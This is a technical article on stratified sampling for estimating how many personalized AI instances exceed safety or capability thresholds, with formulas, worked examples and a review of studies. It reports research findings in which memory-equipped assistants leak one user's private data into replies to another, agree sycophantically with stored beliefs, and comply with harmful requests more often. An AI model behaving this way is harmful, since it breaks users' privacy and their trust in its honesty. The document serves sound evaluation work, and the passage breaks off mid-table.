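# Stratified sampling of personalized AI instances by usage, domain and tenant size

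## What is sampled and what is estimated

Stratified sampling divides a large population into non-overlapping groups, or strata, draws a random sample from each, and combines the results according to the size of each group to estimate something about the whole population. Statistical agencies have used it since the 1930s to measure crop yields and unemployment, among other things. It also suits the many slightly different versions of an AI system that arise when a deployed model learns from its users. A developer may have a hundred thousand such versions and the budget to test a few hundred of them for dangerous capabilities or behavior. From those tests, the developer must estimate what share of all the versions would fail and how far off that estimate could be.

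### One model, many instances

Most AI products run one base model for every customer, with the same weights (the numbers that training sets). The differences come from whatever the product adds. With memory, the system stores notes or past conversations and puts the relevant ones in front of the model when a new request arrives. Retrieval from a customer's own documents works the same way. Al-Tawaha, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Remembering More, Risking More*, express this in one line, here slightly simplified:

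y ~ π(· | x, r(x, ℓ))

The base model π samples a response y given the request x and the context r that memory returns for x after ℓ past interactions. Two customers can send the same x to the same π and still face different odds of a harmful answer, because their r differs. *When Personalization Legitimizes Risks* (2026) compares agents with memory to a baseline agent whose memory always returns nothing. A test of the base model examines exactly this baseline case, which is roughly what a new customer has on the first day. The paper found that agents with memory broke safety rules more often than the baseline, and that the loss of safety varied with the design of the memory.

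Training on a customer's data goes further and changes the model's weights, often through an adapter, a small set of extra weights added to the base model. Microsoft offers an early preview of Copilot Tuning, a service that trains models for a single tenant, a customer organization whose users share one administered deployment. In a testimonial published by Microsoft AI, the software company Optimizely reports that tuning raised a model's score on a benchmark for A/B-testing code from 66.1 to 83.6. The source is a vendor's page and the skill is benign, but the second score could not have been predicted from the first alone. The same could be true of a skill that a developer does not want its customers' models to have.

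A personalized instance is one base model together with the memory, adapter or other learned state of one user or organization. *The Safety Failures We Are Not Instrumenting* (Kasneci and Kasneci, 2026), a perspective piece with no measurements of its own, argues that safety is a property of the whole deployed system, not only the model, and that one-off tests can miss risks that build up through memory updates. For sampling, the weaker claim that instances can differ is enough. It means that a result for one instance, including one with no learned state, may not hold for the others.

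### Unit, frame and outcome

The evaluator has to choose the unit first, since it determines what goes on the list and what a percentage of that list means. In the 1920s, the Italian statisticians Gini and Galvani had to choose a sample of the 1921 census records to keep before the state destroyed the rest. They used whole administrative districts as their unit and kept 29 of the 214. A random draw looked too risky with so few and such large units, so they picked districts by hand to match national averages. Jerzy Neyman (1934), in *On the Two Different Aspects of the Representative Method*, remarked in a footnote that the choice of unit seemed to have predetermined the choice of method. Fienberg and Tanur (1995), in *Reconsidering Neyman on Experimentation and Sampling*, recount that the districts matched the country on seven chosen characteristics but differed substantially on others. A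 developer that tests a handpicked set of "typical" customers risks the same kind of mismatch.

A workable rule for AI products is that two chats belong to the same sampling unit if they run on the same weights and draw on the same memory. This unit is often different from the user. OpenAI offers a project-only memory in ChatGPT, under which chats can draw on other chats in the same project but on nothing outside it, so one person with four such projects has four separate memories. OpenAI's *Projects in ChatGPT* also describes shared projects in which several people work with the same chats, files and instructions, so that many users share one learned state. Microsoft keeps tuning data for as long as the tuned agent stays active, which suggests that the unit there is the tuned agent, of which a tenant may have several.

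When tenants differ in size, the share of adapters that fail can differ from the share of users served by failing adapters. Suppose ten tenants each have one adapter and no other learned state. Nine tenants have 100 users each, the tenth has 50,000, and only the tenth tenant's adapter fails the test. Then 10 percent of adapters fail, but 98 percent of users are served by a failing adapter, and both figures are correct. Neyman warned that the size of a stratum is the number of sampling units in it, not the number of people, and the warning applies here.

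Smaller sampling units usually give a more precise estimate because members of a large unit tend to resemble one another. Testing everyone in one tenant therefore provides less information than testing the same number of people across many tenants. For a sample of 15 percent of a population, Neyman thought it much safer to draw 3,000 small units than 30 large ones.

The sampling frame is the list of instances from which the evaluator draws the sample, along with the recorded traits that will define the strata. An instance missing from the frame cannot be selected, and the estimate does not cover it. The frame needs a reference date because memories grow and accounts close. It should also record which learning features are on for each account. OpenAI, for example, leaves its improved memory off by default in certain regulated workspaces.

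The evaluator fixes a test and a threshold in advance, runs the test on each sampled instance, and records 1 (an exceedance) if the score is above the threshold and 0 otherwise. Some tests produce a binary outcome directly. For agents that can use files and tools, Al-Tawaha and colleagues planted unique marker strings among the credentials and counted a violation whenever a marker appeared in the agent's reply, in a file it wrote or in the log of its tool calls. For office assistants, they used a language model as judge, which agreed with human annotators about 91 percent of the time. Such errors matter a good deal when exceedances are rare. If 1 percent of instances truly exceed the threshold and the test wrongly flags 2 percent of the others, most of the recorded exceedances are false, whatever the sampling design.

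Test prompts can end up in the instance's memory and change it, so the evaluator should work on a read-only copy, as Al-Tawaha and colleagues did. The same instance can also pass one run and fail the next, because models generate text at random. *Do AI Agents need Preventive Care?* (Jiang and Colditz, 2026) reports sandbox experiments in which two agents built on the same model were given the same task, and in 19 percent of pairs one was right and the other wrong. The agents had separate work histories, but some of that disagreement may be chance. Averaging the score over a fixed number of runs makes the 1 or 0 more stable, but an exceedance always means "exceeded the threshold under this protocol".

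### The target and the estimator

Let N be the number of instances in the frame and N_h the number in stratum h. The exceedance rate p_h is the share of instances in stratum h that exceed the threshold. The fleet-wide share is the average of these rates, each counted according to the size of its stratum:

P = Σ (N_h / N) p_h

The sum runs over all strata. P gives every instance the same importance, whether it handles three messages a month or three million.

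Nobody knows p_h without testing the whole stratum, so the evaluator draws n_h instances at random from the N_h, without replacement, and finds x_h exceedances among them. The stratified estimator puts the observed share in place of the unknown one:

P̂ = Σ (N_h / N) (x_h / n_h)

*Test Case Selection for Deep Neural Networks* (2026) uses this same formula to estimate how often a neural network fails on a pool of inputs. In *TS-Neyman*, Morikawa, Pervin and Kim (2026) write it in an equivalent form that multiplies each observation by N_h / n_h. This multiplier is the design weight, the number of instances that each tested instance represents. It is the inverse of the probability n_h / N_h that an instance in stratum h enters the sample (*Probability Sampling Designs*, 2016). If the evaluator tests 50 of the 5,000 instances in a stratum, each tested instance represents 100.

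Leaving out the weights is an easy and serious mistake. *RealCompanion* (2026), a benchmark built from real long-running conversations, contains 1,169 usable messages drawn without regard to whether answering them requires memory, and 40 of these require it. It also contains an enriched set of 364 messages chosen because they require memory. Pooling the two sets would suggest that about 26 percent of messages need memory, compared with about 3 percent in the unselected set. The paper therefore warns against the pooled figure and uses the enriched set only for comparisons, not to estimate a rate.

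How far P̂ tends to stray from P depends on its variance, which Morikawa and colleagues give as

Var(P̂) = Σ (N_h / N)² × (1 − n_h / N_h) × S_h² / n_h

Here S_h² is the exceedance variance, p_h(1 − p_h), which measures how mixed the stratum is. It is zero if all or none of the instances exceed the threshold and largest, at 0.25, if half do. The exact version multiplies this by N_h / (N_h − 1), which matters only in very small strata. Dividing by n_h makes each term shrink as more tests are run in the stratum. The squared share (N_h / N)² gives an error in a large stratum more weight than the same error in a small one. The terms add up because the strata are sampled independently. The square root of the total is the standard error, the typical distance between the estimate and the true value.

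The factor 1 − n_h / N_h, called the finite-population term, lowers the variance because tested instances are no longer uncertain. If the evaluator tests 30 of the 40 largest tenants' adapters, the factor is 0.25 and the variance from that stratum falls by three quarters. Testing all 40 makes the factor zero, and survey statisticians call this a take-all stratum. In a stratum of 90,000 instances with 300 tests, the factor is 0.997 and hardly changes the variance. This is why, as *Sample survey theory and methods* notes, precision depends mostly on sample size and very little on the fraction of the population sampled, so a fleet ten times larger does not need ten times as many tests.

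### Why a simple random sample wastes tests

A hypothetical fleet has 10,000 instances in two strata. Stratum A has 1,000 instances and an exceedance rate of 10 percent. Stratum B has 9,000 instances and a rate of 0.1 percent. The fleet therefore has 109 exceedances, so P is 1.09 percent. The evaluator can run 200 tests.

| Stratum | Instances | Exceedances | Tests in a simple random sample (on average) | Tests with an equal split | Design weight with an equal split |
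|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1,000 | 100 | 20 | 100 | 10 |
| B | 9,000 | 9 | 180 | 100 | 90 |

A simple random sample ignores the strata and draws 200 instances from the whole list. On average, 180 of them come from B, with only 0.18 exceedances expected among them. That leaves about 20 tests for the stratum that holds 92 percent of the exceedances. The whole sample contains about two exceedances on average, and about one draw in nine contains none. The standard error is 0.73 percentage points, while the quantity being estimated is 1.09 percent.

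With 100 tests in each stratum, the standard error drops to 0.40 points. A simple random sample would need about 630 tests to match that. Most of the gain comes from moving tests to A. If the evaluator keeps the strata but gives A 20 tests and B 180, the standard error is 0.70 points, barely better than with no strata. The best split depends on both the size of each stratum and how mixed its results are, and in this example it happens to be close to equal. Because an equal split oversamples A, the results need to be weighted. The sample contains about ten exceedances in 200 tests, a raw rate of 5 percent, which weighting brings back to about 1 percent.

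All of this assumes that the evaluator can tell A from B before testing. If the recorded traits don't help predict which instances exceed the threshold, both strata will have similar rates and stratifying will help little.

### When the estimate is unbiased

A poor choice of strata makes the estimate less precise but does not bias it. In a random sample from stratum h, the expected share of exceedances is p_h, however much the instances in the stratum differ. Weighting each stratum's sample share by N_h / N and summing over the strata gives P̂, so the expected value of P̂ is P. Even strata based on the last digit of the account number would give an unbiased estimate. Neyman stressed in 1934 that the estimate rests on no hypothesis about the population, provided that the sample includes units from every stratum.

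The guarantee requires three things. The evaluator must fix the strata before drawing the sample, because redrawing the boundaries around the failures would invalidate the guarantee. The stratum sizes N_h must be correct, because they set the weights, and running more tests does not correct a wrong weight. Every stratum also needs its own random sample, including those where few failures are expected. Neyman advised caution about skipping a stratum where only 5 percent of people belong to the group under study when another has 60 percent, because the low-rate stratum may be large enough to contain just as many of them.

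An unbiased estimate is correct on average over all possible draws, but the evaluator gets only one draw, and its estimate can be too low or too high. In the toy fleet, 100 tests in stratum B find no exceedance in about 90 percent of draws, and the estimate then averages 1.0 percent, which is slightly low. In the other draws, each exceedance found in B has a weight of 90 and raises the estimate by 0.9 percentage points. The average over all possible draws is exactly 1.09 percent.

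### Where the method comes from

The British statistician Arthur Bowley had worked out the theory of stratified samples by 1926, but only for samples that take the same fraction of every stratum. In a paper read to the Royal Statistical Society in June 1934, Neyman let the sample sizes vary freely, gave the variance, and derived the allocation that minimizes it, now called Neyman allocation. The Russian statistician Alexander Tschuprow (also Chuprov or Tchouproff) had published the same result in 1923. According to Lusinchi (2020), in *Chuprov and Neyman*, nobody noticed until 1950, when a statistician found the earlier formulas and wrote to Neyman, who published an acknowledgment in 1952. Some authors now credit both men; *Optimality of the recursive Neyman allocation* (2021) uses the name Tchuprov-Neyman allocation. Fienberg and Tanur think Neyman's version had more influence because Tschuprow's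 papers were abstract and far removed from real surveys, while Neyman gave practitioners a procedure they could use.

Researchers have since applied the method to AI evaluation, but their populations consist of questions or answers for a single model. *Active Testing of Large Language Models via Approximate Neyman Allocation* (2026) stratifies the questions in a test set, and Morikawa and colleagues likewise define their population as the items on which one fixed model may err. *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026) stratifies a model's outputs to decide which ones people should check.

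As of December 2026, no published study appears to have drawn a stratified random sample of deployed personalized instances. The cohort design of Jiang and Colditz comes closest. It treats the individual agent as the unit, as a medical study treats a person, and requires a defined sampling frame. But its 200 agents in one study and 106 in the other worked through assigned tasks in a sandbox, and Jiang and Colditz say that the results do not describe how deployed agents behave. Applying stratified sampling to a live fleet therefore means borrowing the method from population surveys and model evaluation. The mathematics is the same whatever the units are, but whether a developer's usage records can separate one kind of instance from another has to be tested.

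## Do usage, domain and tenant size predict exceedance?

A developer usually knows how much each customer uses the product, roughly what for, and how large the customer is, so all three traits are easy to stratify on. But when exceedances are rare, stratifying on a trait helps only if exceedance rates differ greatly between its strata.

### How large a difference is worth having

The variance of a 1-or-0 outcome over the whole fleet splits into two sums:

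P(1 − P) = Σ (N_h / N) p_h(1 − p_h) + Σ (N_h / N)(p_h − P)²

The first sum is the variation within strata, and the second is the variation between them. Both contribute to the variance of an estimate from a simple random sample, but only the first contributes when a stratified sample allocates tests in proportion to stratum size. Stratifying by the trait therefore removes a share of the variance equal to the second sum divided by the total.

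If a trait divides a fleet into equal halves with exceedance rates of 15 and 40 percent, stratifying on it removes about 8 percent of the variance in the estimated overall rate. If the rates are 1 and 3 percent, it removes only half of 1 percent, even though one half is three times as risky as the other. Shifting tests toward the riskier half helps, but in that case even the best allocation reduces the variance by only about 7 percent.

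In the toy fleet with strata A and B, the variance fell much further, by about 70 percent, because a tenth of the instances held 92 percent of the exceedances. When exceedances are rare, a trait is useful only if it identifies a small part of the fleet that contains most of them. A trait that only doubles or triples the risk leaves the estimate almost as uncertain as before.

### Interaction volume

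Usage volume has the most direct evidence of the three, but counting violations as usage grows does not isolate its effect. Al-Tawaha and colleagues first had an agent answer 1,867 emails from an Enron employee's mailbox and kept a running count of its safety violations. The count rose for the agent with memory, but it also rose for an agent without memory, because the emails became more sensitive as the company approached collapse. A developer that compares heavy and light users in its raw logs faces the same problem, since heavy users may make riskier requests.

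Their main experiment therefore kept the questions fixed and changed only the memory. They reset the agent, replayed the first few hundred or thousand interactions of a stream to fill its memory, and then put the same 40 probes to a read-only copy. They repeated this every 200 interactions. Two streams, one for a medical practice and one for a university registrar, were synthetic and had about 4,000 interactions each. The others came from Enron mailboxes. The same model also answered each probe without memory. A violation counted as memory-induced only if the answer with memory was unsafe, the answer without memory was safe, and the unsafe content matched something in the retrieved memory. In a typical case, an assistant includes Patient A's treatment history in a reply to Patient B, who has the same illness.

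Violations rose to about 0.3–0.5 of probes on the synthetic streams with memory designs that search the whole history for related material. The rate stayed flat, often between 0.1 and 0.2, with a short-term memory that favors recent content. Rates on the Enron mailboxes were lower, but the designs ranked the same. To test whether the order of interactions mattered, Al-Tawaha and colleagues shuffled them, first in blocks of 50 and then one by one. Most of the rise remained after both shuffles, although one tree-structured memory did much better after the full shuffle. This is convenient for sampling because a frame can easily include the number of interactions but hardly their order.

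The same pattern appeared in agents that can use files and tools. The researchers filled the memory with 0, 5,000, 10,000 or 20,000 tokens of routine developer conversation (20,000 tokens is roughly 15,000 English words) and ran 20 probes. Violation rates rose with memory length in all seven combinations of model and platform. Claude Haiku 4.5 had the steepest rise and Claude Opus 4.6 the smallest. GPT-5.4's rate leveled off at 0.10 (two of 20 probes) on one platform and reached 0.30 (six of 20) on the other.

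None of these rates estimates how often deployed agents misbehave, and Al-Tawaha and colleagues warn against reading them that way. For the office assistants, they chose the hard probes because at least one memory design had already failed on them in a pilot run. A random set of ordinary probes showed the same upward trend at lower rates. The language model that judged the answers also raised many false alarms. A human annotator confirmed 81 of the 161 memory-induced violations it reported in an audited sample.

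These errors may explain part of the trend, although the paper argues that they inflate every rate equally and cannot create one. The judge wrongly flagged about 17 percent of the safe answers from agents with memory, compared with about 5 percent from agents without it. If the presence of memory triggers false alarms, more memory could trigger more of them. Rates also rose for the tool-using agents, which were tested by searching for planted marker strings, without a judge. The trend is therefore probably real, though it may be less steep for office assistants than reported.

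The usage volume at which risk rises is less clear. In *On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) let agents collect experience from harmless tasks only, then gave them harmful instructions. All seven models complied more often than they had before collecting experience. On a benchmark of browser tasks, GPT-4o's compliance rate rose from 37 to 50 percent and Claude Sonnet 4.5's from 17 to 23 percent. When the researchers replaced the stored experience with extra system instructions of the same length, the rates stayed close to their starting levels, so longer prompts alone do not explain the rise. For agents that kept learning as they worked, most of the increase came early, and the rates then stayed high. Experiments beyond 800 steps found some further decline in safety.

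If a product behaves like this, the largest difference is between an empty memory and a lightly used one, and a boundary between 5,000 and 50,000 messages would separate instances that differ very little. The broad-search memories that Al-Tawaha and colleagues tested kept getting worse over a much longer stretch, so a high boundary would make sense for them.

Product settings can also weaken the link between the number of stored memories and risk. In *When Personalization Legitimizes Risks*, GPT-4o-mini gave harmful help on 23.1 percent of requests without memory. With one memory system, the rate was 25.1 percent when the system retrieved one memory per request and 31.2 percent when it retrieved ten. A product that always retrieves three memories gives the model three whether the customer has fifty stored or five thousand, although the larger store is more likely to contain a matching memory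 that raises the risk.

The experiments report the share of probes that an agent fails, while exceedance is a yes-or-no result for the whole instance. Suppose that an instance exceeds the threshold if it fails more than 8 of 40 probes, and that failures are independent. An instance with a 15 percent chance of failing each probe exceeds the threshold about 14 percent of the time, and one with a 40 percent chance does so about 99 percent of the time. With a threshold of 30 failures, neither would exceed it in practice. The same difference in behavior can therefore make volume an excellent predictor of exceedance or a useless one, depending on the evaluator's threshold.

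The main weakness of the case for volume is that all these experiments follow simulated agents as their memories grow. None compares different customers at one time, as stratified sampling does. Two customers with the same message count may differ more from each other than either has changed in the past six months.

### Subject domain

*When Personalization Legitimizes Risks* tests domain most directly, with its benchmark PS-Bench. The benchmark gives an assistant the dialogue history of one of ten fictional users, covering hobbies, work and plans, and makes 750 harmful requests in eight categories, such as self-harm, hate speech and financial crime. The paper tested five models with five memory systems and found that failure rates rose in most categories with memory. It explains that a harmless memory can make the motive for a harmful request look innocent. In one case, an assistant without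 memory refused to explain how to alter a pottery kiln to melt identifying marks off metal. With memories of the user's hiking and camping trips, the assistant treated the request as an ambitious hobby project.

To test whether the subject of the memories matters, the researchers wrote extra conversations on a single theme (irritability, depression, disease, money trouble or loneliness). They added five conversations to the histories of two users per theme and left the harmful requests unchanged. Failures rose mainly in the categories that matched the theme and stayed level or fell in the others.

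Domain can therefore predict exceedance, but whether it does depends on the subject of the test. Dividing a fleet by whether money is a recurring topic should help an evaluator test for assistance with fraud, but may not help one test for hate speech. Averaging scores across categories weakens the effect. If a theme adds 16 percentage points to one of eight equally weighted categories, it adds only 2 points to the average.

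Pulipaka, Chen and colleagues (2026) studied two other memory failures in *PersistBench*. One is cross-domain leakage, where a memory about one part of a user's life distorts an answer about another. The other is sycophancy, where the model agrees with a stored belief when it should give an objective answer. They gave 18 models sets of 4 to 16 memories, each followed by a question. The median failure rate was 53 percent on the 200 leakage samples and about 98 percent on the 200 sycophancy samples.

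Leakage varied considerably with the pair of domains involved. Memories about education leaked into questions about health at a rate of at least 61 percent, the highest of any pair. This failure occurs when the memory and the question concern different subjects, whereas the failure in PS-Bench occurs when they match. The two results are compatible because the failures differ, but no single ranking of domains from safe to risky will work for every test. When Pulipaka and colleagues randomly swapped memory sets between samples, leakage fell by a factor of 2 to 12. Much of the effect therefore depends on the specific combination of memory and question, which a label such as "health" or "education" captures only roughly.

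Sycophancy hardly differed between domains. Mean failure rates ranged from 89 percent for health to 99 percent for finance, and the finance figure is based on four samples. These rates are weak evidence about ordinary use, because an automated search had selected memories and questions that made models fail, and a sample counted as a failure if the model failed at least once in three attempts. A sample that fails on 22 percent of attempts has about a 53 percent chance of failing at least once in three. Because nearly every sample failed, any real difference between domains would be hard to detect.

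Errors in scoring can also create or hide differences between domains. When Al-Tawaha and colleagues checked their judge against a human annotator, 62 percent of the memory-induced violations it reported in the medical stream were genuine, compared with 29 percent in the registrar stream. If both streams had shown the same raw rate, the true rate in the medical stream would have been about twice that in the registrar stream. An evaluator who compares domains needs a human check of the scoring in each one.

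A developer that does not sort conversations by topic could use the customer's industry instead, and a study of ChatGPT Enterprise, OpenAI's product for large workplaces, gives some idea of how well that would work. *How Organizations Use AI* (Chatterji, Holtz and colleagues, 2026) classified 8.7 million messages from 973 organizations that use the product. Industries differed in which tasks people tried at least once in a week. For example, financial and tax tasks were much more common among users in finance and insurance than elsewhere. But the mix of messages varied much less, and documentation, technical work and communication led across industries.

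*AI in the Enterprise* (Counts, Chen and colleagues, 2026), a study of Microsoft 365 Copilot, adds a reason: most companies contain many job roles, whatever their industry. A bank's assistants with memory include those used by its recruiters and programmers. An industry code therefore cannot stand in for subject domain, at least where each employee has a separate memory. It may work better for an adapter trained on documents from the whole company. It may also help if a single stored conversation is enough to cause a failure, because then it matters which tasks people have ever tried, and industries differ most in this respect.

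Some differences between users have little to do with the subjects they discuss. In a harder version of PS-Bench that tailors requests to each user, one model with a memory system failed on 41 percent of the requests for Deborah, a fictional user who has lost close family members and relies on the assistant emotionally. It failed on 16 percent for Evan, whose conversations are mostly about daily routines. Without memory, the rates were 16 and 7 percent, so the requests account for part of the gap. Emotional dependence could matter for some tests, but topic labels and message counts would not capture it.

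### Tenant size

Large customers are an obvious group to single out, and larger US public companies are more likely to be customers. In Chatterji and colleagues' data, the median public company with ChatGPT Enterprise had 2,934 employees, compared with 424 for other public companies. Instances at large tenants may also have seen the most use, but these figures don't measure that.

Use per employee, however, is lower at larger companies because a smaller share of the staff is active. Among people who use the product in a given week, the number of messages hardly changes with company size. Size, financial characteristics, industry and year together explain only 10 percent of the variation between companies in messages per active user. Use can also vary considerably within a company. Early-career workers send eight or nine more messages a week than the average active user at the same firm.

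Whether tenant size predicts volume depends on the sampling unit. If each user has a separate memory, an active user's memory at a company of 50,000 people has probably seen about as much use as one at a company of 500, so tenant size is almost no guide to volume. If the whole tenant shares one memory or adapter, larger tenants do accumulate more. As an illustration based on the paper's regression, if one company sends 5 messages per employee per week, an otherwise similar company ten times its size would send about 2.25 per employee, or 4.5 times as many in total. Even then, the message count is a better measure of volume than tenant size, and the developer already has it.

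These figures cover one product and only US public companies, so the relationship might look different among small private firms. More importantly, none of the studies discussed here measures exceedance by tenant size. A link is plausible, because a memory shared by many people contains more information about other people, so the assistant has more to leak. Large customers may also negotiate unusual settings. These are still hypotheses, and a developer who wants more precise estimates should test them in a pilot before stratifying by tenant size.

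### Dangerous capability may follow a different pattern

Almost all the evidence above is about whether an agent behaves unsafely by leaking a secret, flattering its user or complying with a request it should refuse. Many developers also want to know whether an instance has become able to do something dangerous, such as breaking into a computer network, but none of these studies measures that. The closest evidence comes from ordinary tasks, where more memory does not always make an agent more capable.

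Some agents clearly improve with experience. *Homer* (2026) describes an agent that answers questions about long videos and builds a library of skills as it works. Its accuracy was 30.6 percent with the library and 27.4 percent without, and the gap widened during the run. *HyperSkill* (2026) reports that its memory design kept improving with experience on three benchmarks, while competing designs with similar final scores could peak early and then stagnate.

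Other results give less reason to treat usage volume as a guide to capability. *Continual Learning Bench* (Asawa, Glaze and colleagues, 2026) found that dedicated memory systems did worse than leaving past interactions in the model's context. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of the field, describes a study in which a memory that the model repeatedly rewrote helped at first but eventually did worse than no memory. In a fleet with such a memory, the heaviest users could have the least capable instances.

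The choice of test also matters, because a capability test made up of new problems could miss what a customer has taught an instance through repetition. In *Learning on the Job* (2026), an agent with fixed weights used stored instructions to solve 22 tasks it had never solved without them. It encountered each task four times, and the first time it did no better than an agent without memory, even when it had already stored lessons from most of the other tasks.

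Time limits have a similar effect. *From AutoResearch to Continual AutoResearch* (2026) compared agents that kept their state between research tasks with agents that started afresh, using five recent models including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. The agents that kept their state found better solutions sooner, but the others often caught up near the deadline. A generous time limit would therefore hide some of the difference between heavily and lightly used instances that a tight one would show.

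Gains of a few points, like Homer's, change exceedance rates only when the base model scores close to the threshold. If it scores far below the threshold, every instance may stay below it even with memory, and no trait will predict exceedance. If the base model scores well above the threshold, nearly all instances exceed it.

### Is memory design a better trait?

In the experiments on volume, the type of memory mattered at least as much as the amount stored. The rate stayed low with short-term memory however long the history was, but not with broad-search memory. PS-Bench allows a wider comparison because it ran every memory system with every model on the same requests.

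| Model | Harmful answers without memory (%) | Lowest rate with memory (%) | Highest rate with memory (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 14.5 | 24.5 (A-Mem) | 29.3 (MemU) |
| GPT-4o-mini | 23.1 | 26.8 (Mem0) | 29.7 (A-Mem) |
| Qwen3-235B | 11.8 | 19.9 (Mem0) | 24.9 (MemU) |
| Qwen3-8B | 8.6 | 14.0 (Mem0) | 22.2 (A-Mem) |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 9.0 | 21.4 (Mem0) | 30.9 (LDAgent) |

These models date from 2024 and 2025, so the levels are out of date, but the pattern is informative. For most of them, turning memory on made a larger difference than switching from the best memory system to the worst. Leakage also varied by base model, ranging on PersistBench from 4 percent for GPT-5.2 to 91 percent for one version of Qwen3.

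Even small changes in how a product handles memory can shift the rates. Pulipaka and colleagues gave the model only memories above a certain similarity to the question. Raising that cutoff from 0 to 60 percent reduced average leakage from 50 percent to zero and sycophancy from 88 to 14 percent, but failures to use relevant memories rose from 20 to 97 percent. Hannoon, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Over-Personalization in LLMs via Structured Memory*, grouped the memories under headings such as health and finance without changing the memories or the model. Across seven models, leakage fell by an average of 8.8 percentage points, while sycophancy barely changed.

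Memory design is a practical trait to use because the developer sets it and can read it from each instance's configuration, so no classifier has to infer it from conversations. However, it may not vary between instances. If every customer has the same model and memory system, changing the design raises or lowers the rate across the whole fleet but doesn't help distinguish one instance from another. Memory design becomes useful as a trait when instances run different model versions, some customers have turned memory off, or the product offers several kinds of memory.

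A developer also cannot rank memory designs by risk from the literature alone. Al-Tawaha and colleagues found more violations with memories that store summaries than with those that keep the original text, because summaries can merge facts about different people. *When Personalization Legitimizes Risks* draws nearly the opposite conclusion. It attributes the relatively good results of Mem0 to its more abstract memories and the poor results of A-Mem to its detailed ones, although A-Mem did best with GPT-4o. The first study looked mainly at leaked information and unauthorized commitments, and the second at compliance with harmful requests, which may explain the disagreement. The ranking of strata by exceedance could also depend on the test.

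All the safety results above come from agents whose weights stayed fixed, so they may not carry over to instances tuned with adapters. Harmless fine-tuning can break a model's contextual privacy, according to the subtitle of *Privacy collapse*, a 2026 paper by Goel and colleagues that Hannoon and colleagues cite. Because tuned instances could have higher or lower rates than the rest, a developer that offers both memory and tuning has good reason to keep them in a separate stratum until it has tested some.

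If model version, memory design or tuning varies across the fleet, it makes sense to stratify by that first. Message volume comes next, but only for designs that search a long history. Among users with short-term memory, strata based on message count would probably have the same exceedance rate. Domain is worth adding when a test has a specific subject and the developer can tell what the memories are about.

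## Drawing the strata

### What to count as volume

The experiments on memory suggest measuring usage by retained interactions, meaning those an instance still holds on the frame's reference date. Al-Tawaha and colleagues gave the same probes to memories of different lengths, so their results concern accumulated history rather than recent activity. Deleted chats do not count, and a memory that keeps only its latest 200 notes stays at 200 however old the account is. Usage reports tend to give other measures, such as messages per week or tokens (the word fragments in which providers meter text). Chatterji and colleagues, for example, compare job roles by weekly messages per active user six months after a company adopts ChatGPT Enterprise.

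Logs from a hospital system show how much a user's rate of use can differ from their total use. In *Real-World Adoption, Use, and Governance of an LLM-Based Electronic Health Record Search*, Yeh, Gao and colleagues (2026) studied 11 months of use of Scout, a tool for searching patient records at Duke University's hospitals. They ranked its 2,635 users by tasks per active day. The busiest fifth, 527 people, did 59 percent of all tasks, but 64 of them used Scout on only one day. The cutoff for this group was 3.77 tasks per active day, so a doctor who ran four tasks one afternoon and never came back would qualify, while a colleague who ran two a day on a hundred days would not, despite running fifty times as many tasks.

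The two measures agree on average, since the busiest fifth of users did about 90 tasks each and everyone else about 16. The main problem is that about two thirds of users started in the last 29 days of the study, after Scout opened to the whole hospital system, so none of them could have built up a long history. Scout kept no memory between tasks, so the study is evidence about patterns of use and not about personalized instances.

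Token counts have a different flaw, which is that ranking users by tokens would partly rank them by the search window they chose. Scout tasks that searched a patient's whole record cost a median of $1.51, compared with $0.13 for those limited to the last 30 days. OpenAI's *How frontier firms are pulling ahead* reports that companies at the 95th percentile of usage generated 3.5 times as many tokens per worker as typical companies, and that message volume explained only 36 percent of the gap. A long answer uses many tokens but may add only one line to the memory, or nothing.

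The other measures are still useful in some cases. For a short-term memory that favors recent content, the number of interactions in the past few weeks is probably a better measure. For agents that spend hours on a single task, the length of the stored memory in tokens makes more sense than the number of tasks, as long as the developer measures what is stored rather than what the model has written.

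### How fast a cut goes out of date

OpenAI's *Enterprise signals* ranks business customers every month by output tokens per active user and compares the top tenth with typical firms, defined as those between the 45th and 55th percentiles. The top tenth generated 2.6 times as many tokens per active user as typical firms in January 2026 and 8.3 times as many in June. A boundary set at five times the typical level would have been well above the top group's figure in January and well below it in June.

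Because OpenAI redraws the ranking each month, these figures do not follow the same companies, and a company can drop out of the top tenth without using the product any less. If an evaluator defines heavy use as "the top tenth", the stratum likewise stays a tenth of the fleet, but the amount of use needed to enter it changes. A fixed count, such as 2,000 retained interactions, keeps the definition constant, and the stratum grows as more instances reach it. The fixed count is better for comparing exceedance rates between rounds of testing, provided the evaluator recounts N_h at each new reference date.

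Heavy use occurs among different kinds of customers. In June the gap was widest in information and technology, at 11.7 times, and narrowest in manufacturing, at 5.3 times. OpenAI's *From assistance to execution* (2026) reports that the gap also appears across company sizes. Individual users may differ even more than companies do. OpenAI's *The state of enterprise AI* (2025) reports that workers at the 95th percentile sent six times as many messages as the median worker, while leading firms sent only twice as many per seat. Where each user has a separate memory, the evaluator should therefore rank memories rather than companies.

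### Three rules for cutting by size

Survey statisticians have long had to cut lists in which a few units hold much of the total, such as lists of businesses and farms. In 1950, Tore Dalenius worked out the condition that the best boundaries satisfy. Let k_h be the boundary between strata h and h + 1, and let m and σ be the mean and standard deviation of the size variable within a stratum. Then, as Horgan (2010), in *Choosing the stratification boundaries*, gives it:

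[σ_h² + (k_h − m_h)²] / σ_h = [σ_(h+1)² + (k_h − m_(h+1))²] / σ_(h+1)

Moving a boundary changes the means and standard deviations on both sides of it, so the equations have no direct solution. The practical rules avoid the need to solve them.

The cumulative square-root rule, which Dalenius published with Joseph Hodges in the 1950s, needs only a histogram. The evaluator divides the size variable into many bins of equal width, takes the square root of the count in each bin, and adds up the roots from the lowest bin upward. The evaluator then sets the boundaries so that the running total rises by about the same amount in each stratum. Here is the calculation for an illustrative fleet of 100,000 instances, with three strata.

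| Retained interactions | Instances | Square root | Running total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0–999 | 70,000 | 265 | 265 |
| 1,000–1,999 | 26,000 | 161 | 426 |
| 2,000–2,999 | 1,400 | 37 | 463 |
| 3,000–3,999 | 900 | 30 | 493 |
| 4,000–4,999 | 600 | 24 | 518 |
| 5,000–5,999 | 400 | 20 | 538 |
| 6,000–6,999 | 280 | 17 | 554 |
| 7,000–7,999 | 200 | 14 | 569 |
| 8,000–8,999 | 130 | 11 | 580 |
| 9,000–9,999 | 90 | 9 | 589 |

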